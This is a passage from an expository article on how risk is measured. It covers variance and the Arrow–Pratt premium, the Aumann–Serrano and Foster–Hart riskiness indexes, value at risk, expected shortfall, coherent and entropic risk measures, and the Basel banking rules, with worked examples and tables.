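Variance has a firmer basis as a measure of risk when the stakes are small. Pratt, in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964, reprinted 1992), and Kenneth Arrow, in 1965, found a formula that links variance to the risk premium. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* gives the derivation.

Suppose a person with wealth w faces a gamble ε with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The risk premium π is the sure payment that leaves the person exactly as well off as the gamble would:

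u(w − π) = E[u(w + ε)].

For a small gamble, we can approximate each side with the first terms of its Taylor series. Let u′ be the slope of the utility function and u″ the rate at which the slope changes, which is negative for a concave function. The left side is then roughly

u(w) − π·u′(w),

and the right side is roughly

u(w) + u′(w)·E[ε] + ½·u″(w)·E[ε²].

Since E[ε] is zero and E[ε²] is σ², setting the two sides equal gives

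π ≈ ½·σ²·r(w), where r(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w).

The premium π is an amount of money that combines the gamble's variance σ² with the person's aversion to risk at a given level of wealth, measured by the Arrow–Pratt coefficient r(w). u″ alone can't measure this aversion, because doubling every utility would double u″ without changing any preference. Dividing by u′ removes the arbitrary unit of utility, and the arbitrary zero affects neither derivative. The premium therefore avoids the problems of scale that make expected disutility hard to use as an amount of risk.

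Bernoulli's two players provide a check on the formula. With logarithmic utility, r(w) is 1/w, and an even bet of 50 ducats has a variance of 2,500. The formula gives a premium of 12.5 ducats for the player with 100 ducats and 6.25 for the player with 200, compared with exact figures of 13.4 and 6.35. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, report Pratt's general result that if r falls as wealth rises, the premium for a given gamble falls too.

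Pratt also showed that if one person's coefficient is higher than another's at every level of wealth, that person will pay at least as high a premium to avoid any gamble, large or small. However, the formula for the size of the premium is reliable only for small gambles. For someone with a fortune of 2,000 and logarithmic utility, the formula and the exact calculation both give a premium of about 2.0 for D. For C, the formula gives 2.5 but the true premium is 3.8, because variance doesn't reflect that C's spread comes from one rare and very large loss. Szpiro's *Risk Aversion in the Not-So-Small* improves the approximation by including skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is.

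Variance also appears in the formula because the formula assumes expected utility theory with a smooth utility function. Under that assumption, if we cut the stakes of a small gamble to a tenth, the variance and the premium fall to about a hundredth. Epstein, in *Behavior under risk*, describes other theories in which the premium is proportional to the standard deviation and so falls only to a tenth. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016) show that some leading alternatives to expected utility need other statistics instead of or alongside the mean and variance. The Arrow–Pratt result is therefore a good reason for an expected-utility maximiser to use variance for small gambles, but a much weaker reason to think that risk is the same thing as variance.

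### Gains that count as risk

Suppose we reverse C into a free 1% chance of winning 1,000. Its variance is still 9,900, although nobody can lose by accepting it. Markowitz knew that lopsidedness might matter. He connected it with a propensity to gamble, and recommended his rule for investment more than for speculation.

An investor who subtracts a multiple of variance from expected value can end up refusing a free chance to win money. For example, an investor might score prospects by their expected value minus 0.03 times their variance. A free 10% chance of winning 100 has an expected value of 10 and a variance of 900, so it scores 10 − 27 = −17. Having nothing scores 0, so the investor prefers nothing. Cox (2008) proves in *Why Risk Is Not Variance* that mean-variance choice violates the principle that a higher probability of a fixed gain is better than a lower one. He suggests that this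 is why safety and reliability analysts insist on defining risk by probabilities and consequences.

In 1969 the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch used a similar problem to argue that mean-variance preferences are incoherent. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) illustrates his paradox with two lottery tickets. The first has an even chance of paying 25 or losing 5, for a mean of 10 and a variance of 225. The second has an even chance of paying 45 or losing 5, for a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. Someone whose mean-variance preferences make them indifferent between these two combinations of mean and variance must be indifferent between the tickets, even though the second is never worse and is better half the time.

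The investor with the scoring rule does even worse. The 25 ticket scores 3.25 and the 45 ticket scores 1.25, so this investor rejects the better ticket. If we also reduce the 45 ticket's loss from 5 to 4, it beats the 25 ticket whether it wins or loses, but its score rises only to about 2.5, so the investor still rejects it.

Borch concluded that no rational investor could be indifferent between different combinations of mean and variance. Johnstone and Lindley consider this too strong, and draw on a reply that Baron published in 1977. An expected-utility maximiser who judges every prospect by its mean and variance alone must have a quadratic utility function. One such function is u(x) = 2ax − x², which rises until x = a and then declines. Its expected utility is 2aμ − μ² − σ², where μ is the mean and σ² is the variance. For someone who is indifferent between the tickets, utility peaks at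 35, halfway between 25 and 45, so those two prizes are equally valuable to them. If we exclude payoffs beyond the peak, Borch's counterexamples disappear.

The reply keeps mean-variance choice consistent, but it describes few investors well. Past the peak of the quadratic utility function, more money makes the investor worse off. Even below the peak, r(w) rises with wealth, so richer people are less willing to take a given risk. John Hicks and Arrow criticised the function on this ground, according to HET Website's account of risk aversion.

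Agreement is easier to defend when all the returns follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. The mean and variance determine a normal distribution completely, so expected utility cannot depend on anything else. If the utility function is also 1 − e^(−κx), for which the Arrow–Pratt coefficient is κ at every level of wealth, the agent ranks prospects by

μ − ½·κ·σ².

This is the expected value minus the Arrow–Pratt premium, and here it is exact even for large risks. Borch's tickets aren't a counterexample, because a prospect with two possible outcomes isn't normal. But tossing a coin to choose between two normal prospects generally creates one that isn't normal, so Johnstone and Lindley call the restriction to normal prospects self-defeating. John Chipman and Baron's answer is that a risk-averse investor will always prefer a portfolio containing some of each asset to a random choice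 between them, and portfolios of jointly normal assets are normal.

Markowitz defended mean-variance analysis on practical grounds. He wrote in 1976 that if the method is inadequate, it "merely gives us the wrong answer at low cost", and that it can closely approximate some investors' expected utility. The approximation may be good enough for a broad share portfolio, but it is little help with a prospect such as C, where nearly all the variance comes from one improbable loss.

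Borch's paradox is an objection to variance but not to other measures of spread. Raising a prize increases both the average and the spread, and the score can fall if the penalty for spread grows faster than the prize, as squared deviations eventually do. Cillo and Delquié (2013), in *Mean-Risk Analysis with Enhanced Behavioral Content*, instead average the differences between pairs of outcomes, and prove that a better payoff never lowers the score as long as the penalty grows no faster than the differences. In the simplest version, the penalty for a prospect with two outcomes is p(1 − p) times the distance between them, where p is the probability of one outcome. The 25 ticket then scores 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, and the better 45 ticket scores 20 − 12.5 = 7.5.

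For the test prospects, this penalty comes to 0, 9, 9.9 and 45, the same as the expected harms measured from the average. It ranks D as far riskier than C, while the standard deviation ranks C as slightly riskier. Both measures are consistent with Rothschild and Stiglitz's ranking, which does not order C and D.

### Counting only the shortfalls

An analyst can stop gains from counting as risk by ignoring deviations above some reference level. Semivariance does this by averaging the squares of the shortfalls, with zero entered for every other outcome. Stricter measures count only the worst few per cent of outcomes. Cillo and Delquié trace the general idea to a 1973 paper by Stone, who noted that a risk measure needs a reference level, a range of deviations to count and a way to weight them. In 1977 Fishburn studied measures that take a fixed target t and average (t − x)^α over the outcomes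 x below it. Setting α to 2 squares the shortfalls, and a higher α gives large shortfalls more weight.

| Prospect | Variance | Semivariance below the average | Semivariance below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sure loss of 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B: 10% chance of losing 100 | 900 | 810 | 1,000 |
| C: 1% chance of losing 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,801 | 10,000 |
| D: even chance of losing 100 or gaining 80 | 8,100 | 4,050 | 5,000 |
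| Free 1% chance of winning 1,000 | 9,900 | 99 | 0 |

Semivariance measured from the average is half the variance for D and almost the same as the variance for C. For the free ticket, it is 99, compared with a variance of 9,900. The ticket still has some risk by this measure because its average is a gain of 10, and the most likely result, winning nothing, is below that.

With a target of zero, the lottery ticket no longer has any risk, but the sure loss has a risk of 100. The figures for A, B and C now equal their expected disutilities when disutility is the square of the loss. This is because any of Fishburn's measures with a fixed target is the expected disutility of someone who minds shortfalls and is indifferent to everything above the target. An analyst who adopts one is therefore back to using a version of the equation that counts only harms. Measuring from the average avoids this,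 because the reference level then changes with the prospect and no single disutility function can reproduce the result. However, it leaves a free lottery ticket with some risk.

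## Indexes of riskiness derived from expected utility

Rothschild and Stiglitz's test does not rank C and D because risk-averse people disagree about them. Two pairs of economists have since used expected utility to give each gamble in a large class a single number for riskiness, which is the same whoever takes the gamble. This is the nearest thing to a compromise between equating risk with expected utility and the rival views, because the number is defined using expected utility but is not anyone's expected utility.

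Both measures apply only to gambles with a positive average and some possible loss. Our example is an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 120, which we call the coin bet. It gains 10 on average.

### The critical level of risk aversion

Aumann and Serrano start from the idea that riskiness is whatever risk-averse people dislike about a gamble. Their duality axiom compares two agents with the same wealth, one more risk-averse than the other. If the more risk-averse agent accepts a gamble, the other must accept any gamble that is less risky. One agent counts as more risk-averse only if the other accepts, at every level of wealth, any gamble that the first accepts at even one level. Few pairs of agents meet that condition, so the axiom is a weak requirement.

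A second axiom, positive homogeneity, requires riskiness to double when all the gains and losses double. Aumann and Serrano proved that only one index satisfies both axioms, apart from the choice of unit. The riskiness of a gamble g is the positive number R for which

E[e^(−g/R)] = 1.

The exponential comes from the utility function −e^(−αw), which describes agents whose Arrow–Pratt coefficient of risk aversion is α at every level of wealth w. Accepting g multiplies their expected utility by E[e^(−αg)], so they accept g exactly when this factor is less than 1, whatever their wealth. Each gamble has one cut-off value of α, below which agents accept it and above which they refuse it. R is 1 divided by the cut-off, so a gamble that only nearly risk-neutral agents will accept has a high riskiness.

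These agents also show why duality leaves little choice of index. Suppose another index rates g as riskier than h, although g has the lower R and hence the higher cut-off. Two agents whose coefficients lie between the two cut-offs will both accept g and refuse h. The more cautious agent then accepts the gamble that the other index rates as riskier, while the bolder one refuses the gamble it rates as safer, which violates duality. Homogeneity deals with ties and fixes the ratios between scores.

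For the coin bet, the equation is ½e^(100/R) + ½e^(−120/R) = 1, so R is about 602. An agent with a constant coefficient of 1/602 is indifferent between taking the bet and leaving it. For normally distributed gambles, R is exactly the variance divided by twice the mean. That formula gives 12,100/20 = 605 for the coin bet, which is close to 602 even though the bet has only two outcomes.

### The critical level of wealth

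Foster and Hart (2009), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, look for the level of wealth below which it becomes risky to accept a gamble. Their R solves

E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0.

For the coin bet this means (1 − 100/R)(1 + 120/R) = 1, so R is 600. A person with 600 keeps five sixths of their wealth after a loss and has six fifths of it after a win, so one loss and one win cancel out. For a person with 300, the loss multiplies wealth by 2/3 and the win by 1.4, so one of each leaves 93% of it. For a person with 1,000, the multipliers are 0.9 and 1.12, which leave 100.8%. Someone who keeps accepting bets that risk a third of their wealth to gain 40% will see it shrink towards zero, even though every bet has a positive average. If they keep risking 10% to gain 12%, their wealth will grow.

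The general result is that an agent who faces a sequence of different gambles, and accepts each one only when their current wealth exceeds its R, will almost surely avoid bankruptcy, defined as wealth dwindling to nothing. *The Foster–Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles* (Riedel and Hellmann, 2013) proves a version of this by showing that the expected logarithm of wealth never falls under this rule.

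Utility does not appear in this justification, but the logarithm is Bernoulli's utility function, and R is the wealth at which an agent with that function is indifferent between accepting and rejecting the gamble. Whoever insures Caius's cargo has a 95% chance of gaining 800 rubles and a 5% chance of losing 9,200. Bernoulli calculated that the insurer needs a fortune of at least 14,243 rubles for the policy to be worth selling, and this amount is the gamble's Foster–Hart riskiness.

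The two measures give nearly the same value for the coin bet because an agent with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 600 has an Arrow–Pratt coefficient of 1/600. They differ more when a gamble is lopsided or its possible loss is large relative to R. The insurer's gamble has an Aumann–Serrano riskiness of only about 10,600.

Changing the prize in the coin bet shows how gains affect the measures. All the Aumann–Serrano figures except the one for the coin bet follow Aumann and Serrano's examples.

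| Even chance of losing 100 or gaining | Aumann–Serrano | Foster–Hart |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 120 | 602 | 600 |
| 300 | 164 | 150 |
| an unlimited amount | 144 | 100 |

Under both measures, a bigger prize always lowers riskiness, so neither has the problem that variance has with Borch's tickets. But no prize can reduce riskiness to zero, whereas the equation allows a large enough prize to offset any possible loss when utility has no upper limit.

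### Ranking gambles by who refuses them

Hart (2011), in *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, reaches the same two rankings without assuming duality or homogeneity. He compares gambles by whether agents would refuse them and keep what they have, whereas the older approach calls one gamble less risky than another when every risk-averse agent prefers it.

One gamble "acceptance dominates" another if every agent who refuses the first, at any given wealth, also refuses the second at that wealth. This ranks more pairs of gambles than requiring all risk-averse agents to prefer one to the other. For instance, the coin bet acceptance dominates the same bet with doubled stakes, although some risk-averse agents prefer the doubled bet because its average is higher.

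Many pairs of gambles remain unranked, as one of Hart's examples shows. The first gamble is an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10. The second has a two-thirds chance of gaining 50 and a one-third chance of losing 20. An agent with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 21 accepts the first and refuses the second. An agent with utility −1/w and a wealth of 39 refuses the first and accepts the second.

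Hart's remedy is to count only refusals that hold across a whole range of cases, and there are two ways to do this:

- **Wealth-uniform dominance.** Any agent who refuses the first gamble at every level of wealth also refuses the second at every level of wealth.
- **Utility-uniform dominance.** At any level of wealth where all agents refuse the first gamble, they all refuse the second too.

Each of these orders is complete, because each ranks gambles by a single number. Hart assumes that agents become no more risk-averse as they get richer. Such an agent refuses a gamble at every wealth exactly when their coefficient of risk aversion never falls below the gamble's cut-off, so wealth-uniform dominance gives the Aumann–Serrano ranking. The logarithmic agent is the least cautious in Hart's class, so at a given wealth all agents in the class refuse a gamble exactly when the logarithmic agent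 does, which is when wealth is no higher than the gamble's Foster–Hart number.

The Aumann–Serrano and Foster–Hart indexes each rank every pair of gambles, but when agents disagree about a pair, the indexes can disagree too. In Hart's example, the first gamble has an Aumann–Serrano riskiness of about 20.8 and the second about 19.1, but their Foster–Hart values are 20 and about 22.1.

### Riskier gambles that people prefer

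A gamble's riskiness on either measure is the same for everyone, while its expected utility depends on who takes it. Consider two people with logarithmic utility, one with wealth of 700 and the other with 10,000. The poorer one prefers the coin bet to the same bet with doubled stakes, and the richer one prefers the doubled bet. Equating risk with expected utility therefore makes doubling the stakes riskier for the poorer person and less risky for the richer one. On both indexes, the doubled bet is twice as risky for both people, and the richer one prefers to take the larger risk. Aumann and Serrano state that riskiness and desirability are not opposites.

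They also discuss a measure that Sarin proposed in 1987, E[e^(−g)], which is the expected disutility of an agent with a constant coefficient of absolute risk aversion of 1. A gamble with a 1% chance of losing 1 and a 99% chance of gaining 2 scores 0.16, and doubling the stakes lowers the score to 0.09. The lower score is correct as expected disutility, because the agent prefers the doubled gamble, but it is odd as a measure of risk, because the possible loss has doubled and its probability has not changed. The Aumann–Serrano index doubles, from about 0.22 to 0.43.

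*Decision-making under risk* (2023) partly supports equating risk with expected utility. It gives axioms under which maximising a utility is the same as minimising a risk measure called "utility-based shortfall risk", which is roughly the smallest sum someone would have to add to a prospect to make it acceptable. The result requires a special axiom about how the agent perceives risk, as well as more familiar axioms about preference. The agent's utility for a whole prospect is then an amount of money, more like a certainty equivalent than an expected utility, and it still varies between agents.

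But the indexes do not obviously measure how dangerous a gamble is. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of facing the coin bet and otherwise nothing happens. This diluted bet has the same riskiness as the coin bet. Aumann and Serrano defend the result by pointing out that an expected-utility maximiser accepts the diluted bet exactly when they accept the original. But an engineer who makes a dangerous event a hundred times less likely would expect a measure of risk to fall. Repetition does not change Aumann and Serrano's index either. A hundred independent coin bets taken together still have a riskiness of 602, although they could lose 10,000.

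Small bets cause a similar problem. An even chance of losing 1 or gaining 1.001 has a riskiness of about 1,001 on both measures, well above the coin bet's, although nobody can lose more than 1 by taking it. The score is high because the bet's average gain is tiny relative to its spread. Both indexes identify the point at which a gamble stops being worth accepting, which depends on its reward as well as its danger. They are therefore more useful for screening investments than for estimating how much harm to expect.

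### The choice of agents

The scores are the same for everyone only once we have chosen which agents the definition covers. Hart requires that agents accept more gambles as they get richer, that they accept fewer when wealth and stakes grow in proportion, and that for every gamble there is some level of wealth at which they refuse it. The last condition excludes the square-root agent, who always accepts an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 4. Without this condition, all agents refuse a gamble only when their wealth is no greater than its largest loss. Utility-uniform dominance then ranks gambles by their largest loss, and the coin bet scores 100 instead of 600.

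Hart defends the first condition by asking how reasonable it is to accept a gamble when one has $1,000 or $1,002 but refuse it when one has $1,001. Excluding the square-root agent is harder to justify. It amounts to judging such an agent too bold for their choices to be evidence of risk.

The score would be higher if it were based on more cautious agents. Foster and Hart (2013) derive a family of critical wealths, one for each constant level of relative risk aversion (the Arrow–Pratt coefficient multiplied by wealth) from 1 upwards. The original measure corresponds to level 1 and is the lowest of the family. At level 2, where utility is −1/w, the critical wealth for the coin bet is 1,200. Avoiding bankruptcy is a reason to choose the lowest critical wealth, but an agent may want more protection.

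*Economic Indices of Absolute and Relative Riskiness* (Schreiber, 2013) shows that the duality axiom gives a different index when applied to percentage returns. Suppose a share priced at 1,000 is equally likely to fall to 900 or rise to 1,120, and a share priced at 100 is equally likely to fall to 50 or rise to 210. The Aumann–Serrano scores for buying one share are 602 and about 96. Schreiber's relative index, which assumes that people invest their whole wealth, gives 1.5 and about 10.5. The expensive share is therefore riskier than the cheap one for someone buying a single share, but less risky for someone investing everything they have.

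Some of these differences disappear over short periods. Schreiber (2012) finds that, for assets whose prices follow random processes, acceptance dominance becomes complete as the investment horizon shrinks, and the Aumann–Serrano and Foster–Hart rankings then coincide. However, *Short-Term Investments and Indices of Risk* (2020) shows that the appropriate index still depends on what the investor is deciding. For example, standard deviation gives the right ranking when the investor is deciding how large a risk premium an asset requires.

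The Foster–Hart measure also has difficulty with continuous distributions. Riedel and Hellmann found that its equation has no solution for a gamble spread evenly between a loss of 100 and a gain of 200. When they approximate this gamble with finer and finer lists of outcomes, the scores approach 100, the largest possible loss. By comparison, a gamble with an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 200 scores 200. They also found that the measure, once extended to continuous distributions, is not consistent over time, because one gamble can be certain to score higher than another tomorrow without scoring higher today.

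### Prospects that lose on average

Neither index is defined for any of the four test prospects, because each prospect loses 10 on average. Every risk-averse agent refuses such a prospect at every level of wealth, so there is no cut-off. Hart suggests we could define the riskiness as infinite. A, B, C and D would then tie with each other and with every risk of fire, flood or reactor accident that offers no compensating gain.

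Schnytzer and Westreich (2013), in *A global index of riskiness*, extend the Aumann–Serrano index to gambles with a negative average by including agents who like risk. This could help with D, but not with A, B or C, which offer no gain, so even the keenest gambler would turn them down. Under the extension, raising the stake on a bet that loses on average also lowers its riskiness, a strange consequence that Schnytzer and Westreich describe in *Attitudes to Risk and Roulette* (2010).

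Li takes another approach and attaches a price to each gamble. If someone receives 20 for taking on one of the test prospects, its average becomes a gain of 10. A is then a sure gain, which has a riskiness of zero under Hart's convention, and the other prospects have ordinary scores.

| Prospect, with a payment of 20 | Aumann–Serrano | Foster–Hart |
|---|---|---|
| A: sure gain of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 10% chance of losing 80, otherwise a gain of 20 | 66 | 99 |
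| C: 1% chance of losing 980, otherwise a gain of 20 | 783 | 1,228 |
| D: even chance of losing 80 or gaining 100 | 402 | 400 |

Both measures rank C as the riskiest, followed by D and then B. However, the scores depend on the payment as well as the prospect. A larger payment would lower the scores of B, C and D, and the scores rise without limit as the payment falls towards 10. An insurer deciding what to charge can use the proposed payment in the calculation, but people living below a dam usually have no payment to use.

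## Risk as the size of the worst losses

Neither the Aumann–Serrano index nor the Foster–Hart measure gives a finite score to a prospect that loses on average. Regulators of banks and insurers can't ignore such prospects, because one of them may bankrupt a firm. These regulators measure risk as the amount of money the firm would need to survive a bad outcome.

*The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) puts the idea in general terms. A supervisor decides which financial positions are acceptable, and the risk of any position is the smallest amount of cash that, added to it, would make it acceptable. If the position would still be acceptable after the owner withdrew some cash, its risk is negative. Because this risk is an amount of cash, it avoids the problem of choosing a baseline for expected disutility.

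The regulator also has a reason to give possible gains little weight. When the same person gets the gains and takes the losses from a gamble, a bigger prize can make up for a bigger loss. But a bank's profits go mainly to its shareholders, while its creditors lose money if it fails. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, therefore see a problem in any rule that lets a firm more exposed to default hold less capital because it might also make larger profits.

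### Two measures of the tail

The value at risk of a prospect at the 95% level is the smallest amount m for which the chance of losing more than m is at most 5%. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. In both measures, gains count as negative losses.

| Prospect | Value at risk, 95% | Expected shortfall, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| A: sure loss of 10 | 10 | 10 |
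| B: 10% chance of losing 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C: 1% chance of losing 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| D: even chance of losing 100 or gaining 80 | 100 | 100 |

B loses 100 in 10% of cases, so a firm with less than 100 would run short too often. C loses money in only 1% of cases, so a firm with no capital meets the 95% standard. C's value at risk is therefore zero, and it would still be zero if the possible loss were a million. The worst 5% of cases for C are the 1% in which it loses 1,000 and another 4% in which it loses nothing, so its expected shortfall is the average of these, 200. C is the safest of the four by value at risk, safer even than a sure loss of 10, but the riskiest by expected shortfall.

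D's possible gain affects neither score, because the worst 5% of D's cases are all losses. Raising the gain to 1,000 would change D's expected disutility but leave both scores the same.

Value at risk can change abruptly, as the case of Caius's insurer shows. The insurer has a 95% chance of gaining 800 rubles and a 5% chance of losing 9,200. Because the chance of a loss is exactly 5%, value at risk at 95% is −800, which implies that the insurer could take out 800 rubles and still meet the standard. If six ships in a hundred sank instead of five, value at risk would jump to 9,200. Expected shortfall is 9,200 whether five or six ships in a hundred sink, and would be 7,200 if only four did.

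The choice of level matters as much as the choice of formula. At 90%, B, C and D all have an expected shortfall of 100, but at 99%, C's rises to 1,000. If we average over all cases instead of the worst few, expected shortfall equals the expected loss, which is 10 for every prospect. The level, which someone has to choose, therefore works rather like a risk attitude.

The choice of measure matters little when losses follow a normal distribution. At 95%, value at risk is then the expected loss plus 1.64 standard deviations, and expected shortfall is the expected loss plus 2.06 standard deviations. Both measures therefore rank normal positions with the same mean in the same order as variance does. The rankings differ for prospects like C, where a rare event accounts for most of the danger.

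### The coherence axioms

Dissatisfaction with value at risk led to a search for general principles. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure that has all of them coherent:

1. Monotonicity: if one position never does worse than another, it needs no more capital.
2. Translation invariance: adding a sum of cash to a position reduces the capital it needs by exactly that sum.
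3. Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles the capital it needs, and likewise for any other multiple.
4. Subadditivity: two positions together need no more capital than the sum of what they need separately.

Variance fails the second property because adding cash to a position leaves its variance unchanged. Value at risk satisfies the first three properties but not the fourth.

Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. Each loan has a value at risk of zero at the 95% level, because its chance of loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the two loans together have a value at risk of 100. If a regulator set capital requirements by value at risk, a bank could split its loans between two subsidiaries and hold no capital in either. Value at risk also discourages diversification. A single loan of 100 requires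 no capital, but if the bank lends 50 to each of two such borrowers, it must hold 50.

The expected shortfall of each loan is (4% × 100) / 5%, or 80. For the pair, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 0.16% in which both loans fail and another 4.84% in which one fails, so the average loss in those cases is 103.2. This is well below 160, the sum of the two loans' separate shortfalls, so diversification lowers the measured risk here. Expected shortfall satisfies all four axioms.

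Under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure is the highest expected loss that a position could have under some set of probability models. For expected shortfall at 95%, the set contains every model that makes no event more than 20 times as probable as in the original. C's chance of losing 1,000 can then rise from 1% to 20%, for an expected loss of 200. B's chance of losing 100 can rise from 10% to certainty, for an expected loss of 100. An expected-utility maximiser expresses caution by making large losses count for more, whereas expected shortfall makes bad outcomes more probable and leaves the losses unchanged.

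Two of the axioms have drawn objections. Föllmer and Weber find positive homogeneity questionable, because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable however much its owner enlarges it. They prefer the wider class of convex measures, which keep the principle that diversification should not increase risk but allow the required capital to grow faster than the position. The other objection is to translation invariance, which gives A a risk of 10 even though its loss is certain. Someone who thinks a certain loss involves no risk can subtract the expected loss from the expected shortfall, which leaves 0 for A, 90 for B and D, and 190 for C.

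Value at risk still has a statistical advantage, because it hardly depends on the size of very rare losses, which nobody can estimate accurately. If an analyst thinks C's possible loss is 1,000 when it is really 3,000, the expected shortfall will be 200 when it should be 600, while the value at risk will be zero either way. Statisticians call an estimate robust if small errors about the distribution can't change it much. Föllmer and Weber report that Kou and Peng proposed returning to value at risk for this reason in 2014. But value at risk is robust here because it ignores the loss that a regulator of C would most want to know about.

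### The Basel change

In May 2012, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall. In the consultation document, which Herdegen and colleagues quote, the committee wrote that value at risk could not capture "tail risk", and that expected shortfall considers both the size and the likelihood of losses beyond the chosen level. It expected some practical difficulties but thought the benefits outweighed them. The change became part of the Basel III accord through rules for banks' trading activities called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. Wang and Zitikis (2020) concluded from this change that expected shortfall was now the most important risk measure in banking practice. Insurance regulators use it too, notably in the Swiss Solvency Test.

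Putting the rules into force has taken much longer than agreeing on them. The European Commission has applied the rest of Basel III since January 2025 but postponed the trading rules by two years, because it feared that EU banks would be at a disadvantage if other countries delayed. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted a further regulation on 4 June 2026, which brings in the rules on 1 January 2027 with temporary adjustments for three years. According to AFME (2026), a trade association for European banks, the adjustments include a multiplier that offsets any rise in capital requirements for market risk until the end of 2029. Invezz's *EU extends timeline for trading risk capital framework by three years* (2026) reports that member states and the European Parliament had six months to veto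 the regulation.

The European Commission expects the United Kingdom to apply the standardised version of the rules from 2027 and the version based on banks' internal models from 2028. US regulators published a new proposal on 19 March 2026, but *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) notes that the proposal sets no deadline. EU banks will thus have to calculate their risk the new way well before the result can raise their capital requirements.

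### Expected utility as an amount of capital

Anyone who equates risk with expected disutility could average the disutilities of the possible losses and convert the result into the sure loss that is equally bad. This certainty equivalent is also an amount of money, so it might seem to offer a compromise with the regulator.

But most certainty equivalents don't rise by exactly the amount of cash added. The square-root agent values an even chance of 0 or 100 at 25. If the agent also receives 576 in cash, the possible totals are 576 and 676, whose square roots are 24 and 26. The average is 25, so the certainty equivalent is now 625. It has risen by 600, although the agent received only 576, because the extra wealth made the agent less averse to the gamble. If a regulator used this certainty equivalent to set capital, adding capital would change a bank's requirement by a different amount from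 the one the bank added.

Only one family of certainty equivalents avoids this:

entropic risk = (1/t)·log E[exp(tL)],

where t is positive, together with the expected loss, which is the limit as t approaches zero. (Negative values of t also work, but they describe people who seek risk.) Föllmer and Weber trace the result to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1931. Cominetti and Torrico (2013), in *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing*, prove it on the assumption that disutility is a continuous, strictly increasing function of loss.

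The proof compares a small chance of a loss with and without a further sure loss. Let c be the disutility function, with c(0) = 0, and suppose that a probability p of losing z is exactly as bad as a sure loss of ε. Then

p·c(z) = c(ε).

If a further sure loss of m raises the certainty equivalent by exactly m, then

p·c(z + m) + (1 − p)·c(m) = c(ε + m).

Subtracting c(m) from both sides of the second equation and dividing by the first gives

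[c(z + m) − c(m)] / c(z) = [c(ε + m) − c(m)] / c(ε).

The left side doesn't depend on p. As p shrinks towards zero, so does ε, and the right side approaches c′(m)/c′(0). The added badness of losing another z after losing m must therefore equal the badness of losing z in the first place, multiplied by a factor that depends only on m. The only increasing functions with this property are straight lines and exponentials.

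An agent with an exponential disutility function has the same Arrow–Pratt coefficient, t, at every level of wealth, so extra cash doesn't change their attitude to a gamble. The entropic measure ranks prospects exactly as that agent's expected disutility does, and it is also a valid capital requirement.

| Entropic risk | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t close to 0 (expected loss) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
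| t = 0.001 | 10 | 10.5 | 17.0 | 14.0 |
| t = 0.01 | 10 | 15.9 | 540 | 46 |
| t without limit (worst loss) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

C is the riskiest prospect for both intermediate values of t, but its score is about 17 for one and 540 for the other. A regulator who adopted the measure would have to defend a particular t, and how much banks had to hold against rare losses would depend heavily on that choice.

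The Aumann–Serrano index reverses the question: it is 1 divided by the t at which a gamble needs no capital.

Unlike squaring the losses, the entropic measure also lets an engineer assess independent hazards separately and add up their risks. With t = 0.01, two independent hazards like B have an entropic risk of 15.9 each and 31.7 together (figures rounded). If one storm would trigger both, their combined risk is 49.4, which is more than the sum.

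Value at risk and expected shortfall lack this property, and adding the same independent risk to two options can reverse their ranking. Cominetti and Torrico give the example of a driver choosing between two routes. Suppose travel times are normally distributed and the driver scores each route by its mean plus one standard deviation, which amounts to using value at risk at about the 84% level. The first route has a mean of 11 and a variance of 1, for a score of 12. The second has a mean of 10 and a variance of 5, for a score of 12.24, so the driver prefers the first. But if both routes lead to another road with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, the scores for the whole trip are 22.73 and 22.65, and the driver should switch to the second route even though neither route has changed.

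However, the entropic measure is not coherent, although it is convex. It violates positive homogeneity, the requirement that doubling a loss doubles its risk. A single hazard with twice B's loss has an entropic risk of 49.4, the same as the storm's and more than twice B's 15.9. Whether that is a fault depends on how convincing one finds the requirement.

A regulator can also use expected utility only to set a standard for acceptable positions, and then measure risk as the cash a position needs to meet it. This is the utility-based shortfall risk mentioned earlier, and the entropic measure is a special case of it. Suppose a position is acceptable if its expected disutility, here the average squared loss with gains counted as zero, is no more than 100. A already meets this standard, so it needs no cash. B needs about 68, because covering the first 68 of its loss leaves a 10% chance of losing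 32, and 10% of 32² is about 100. D needs about 86 and C needs 900.

### Where the two families overlap

Value at risk and expected shortfall both satisfy translation invariance and positive homogeneity. In *Rating Criteria, Risk Measures, and Risk Consistency*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a measure with these properties can be an expected disutility only if it is an expected loss, possibly calculated with adjusted probabilities. This holds even when the disutility of a loss can depend on the circumstances in which it occurs. So no utility function can make expected shortfall an expected disutility.

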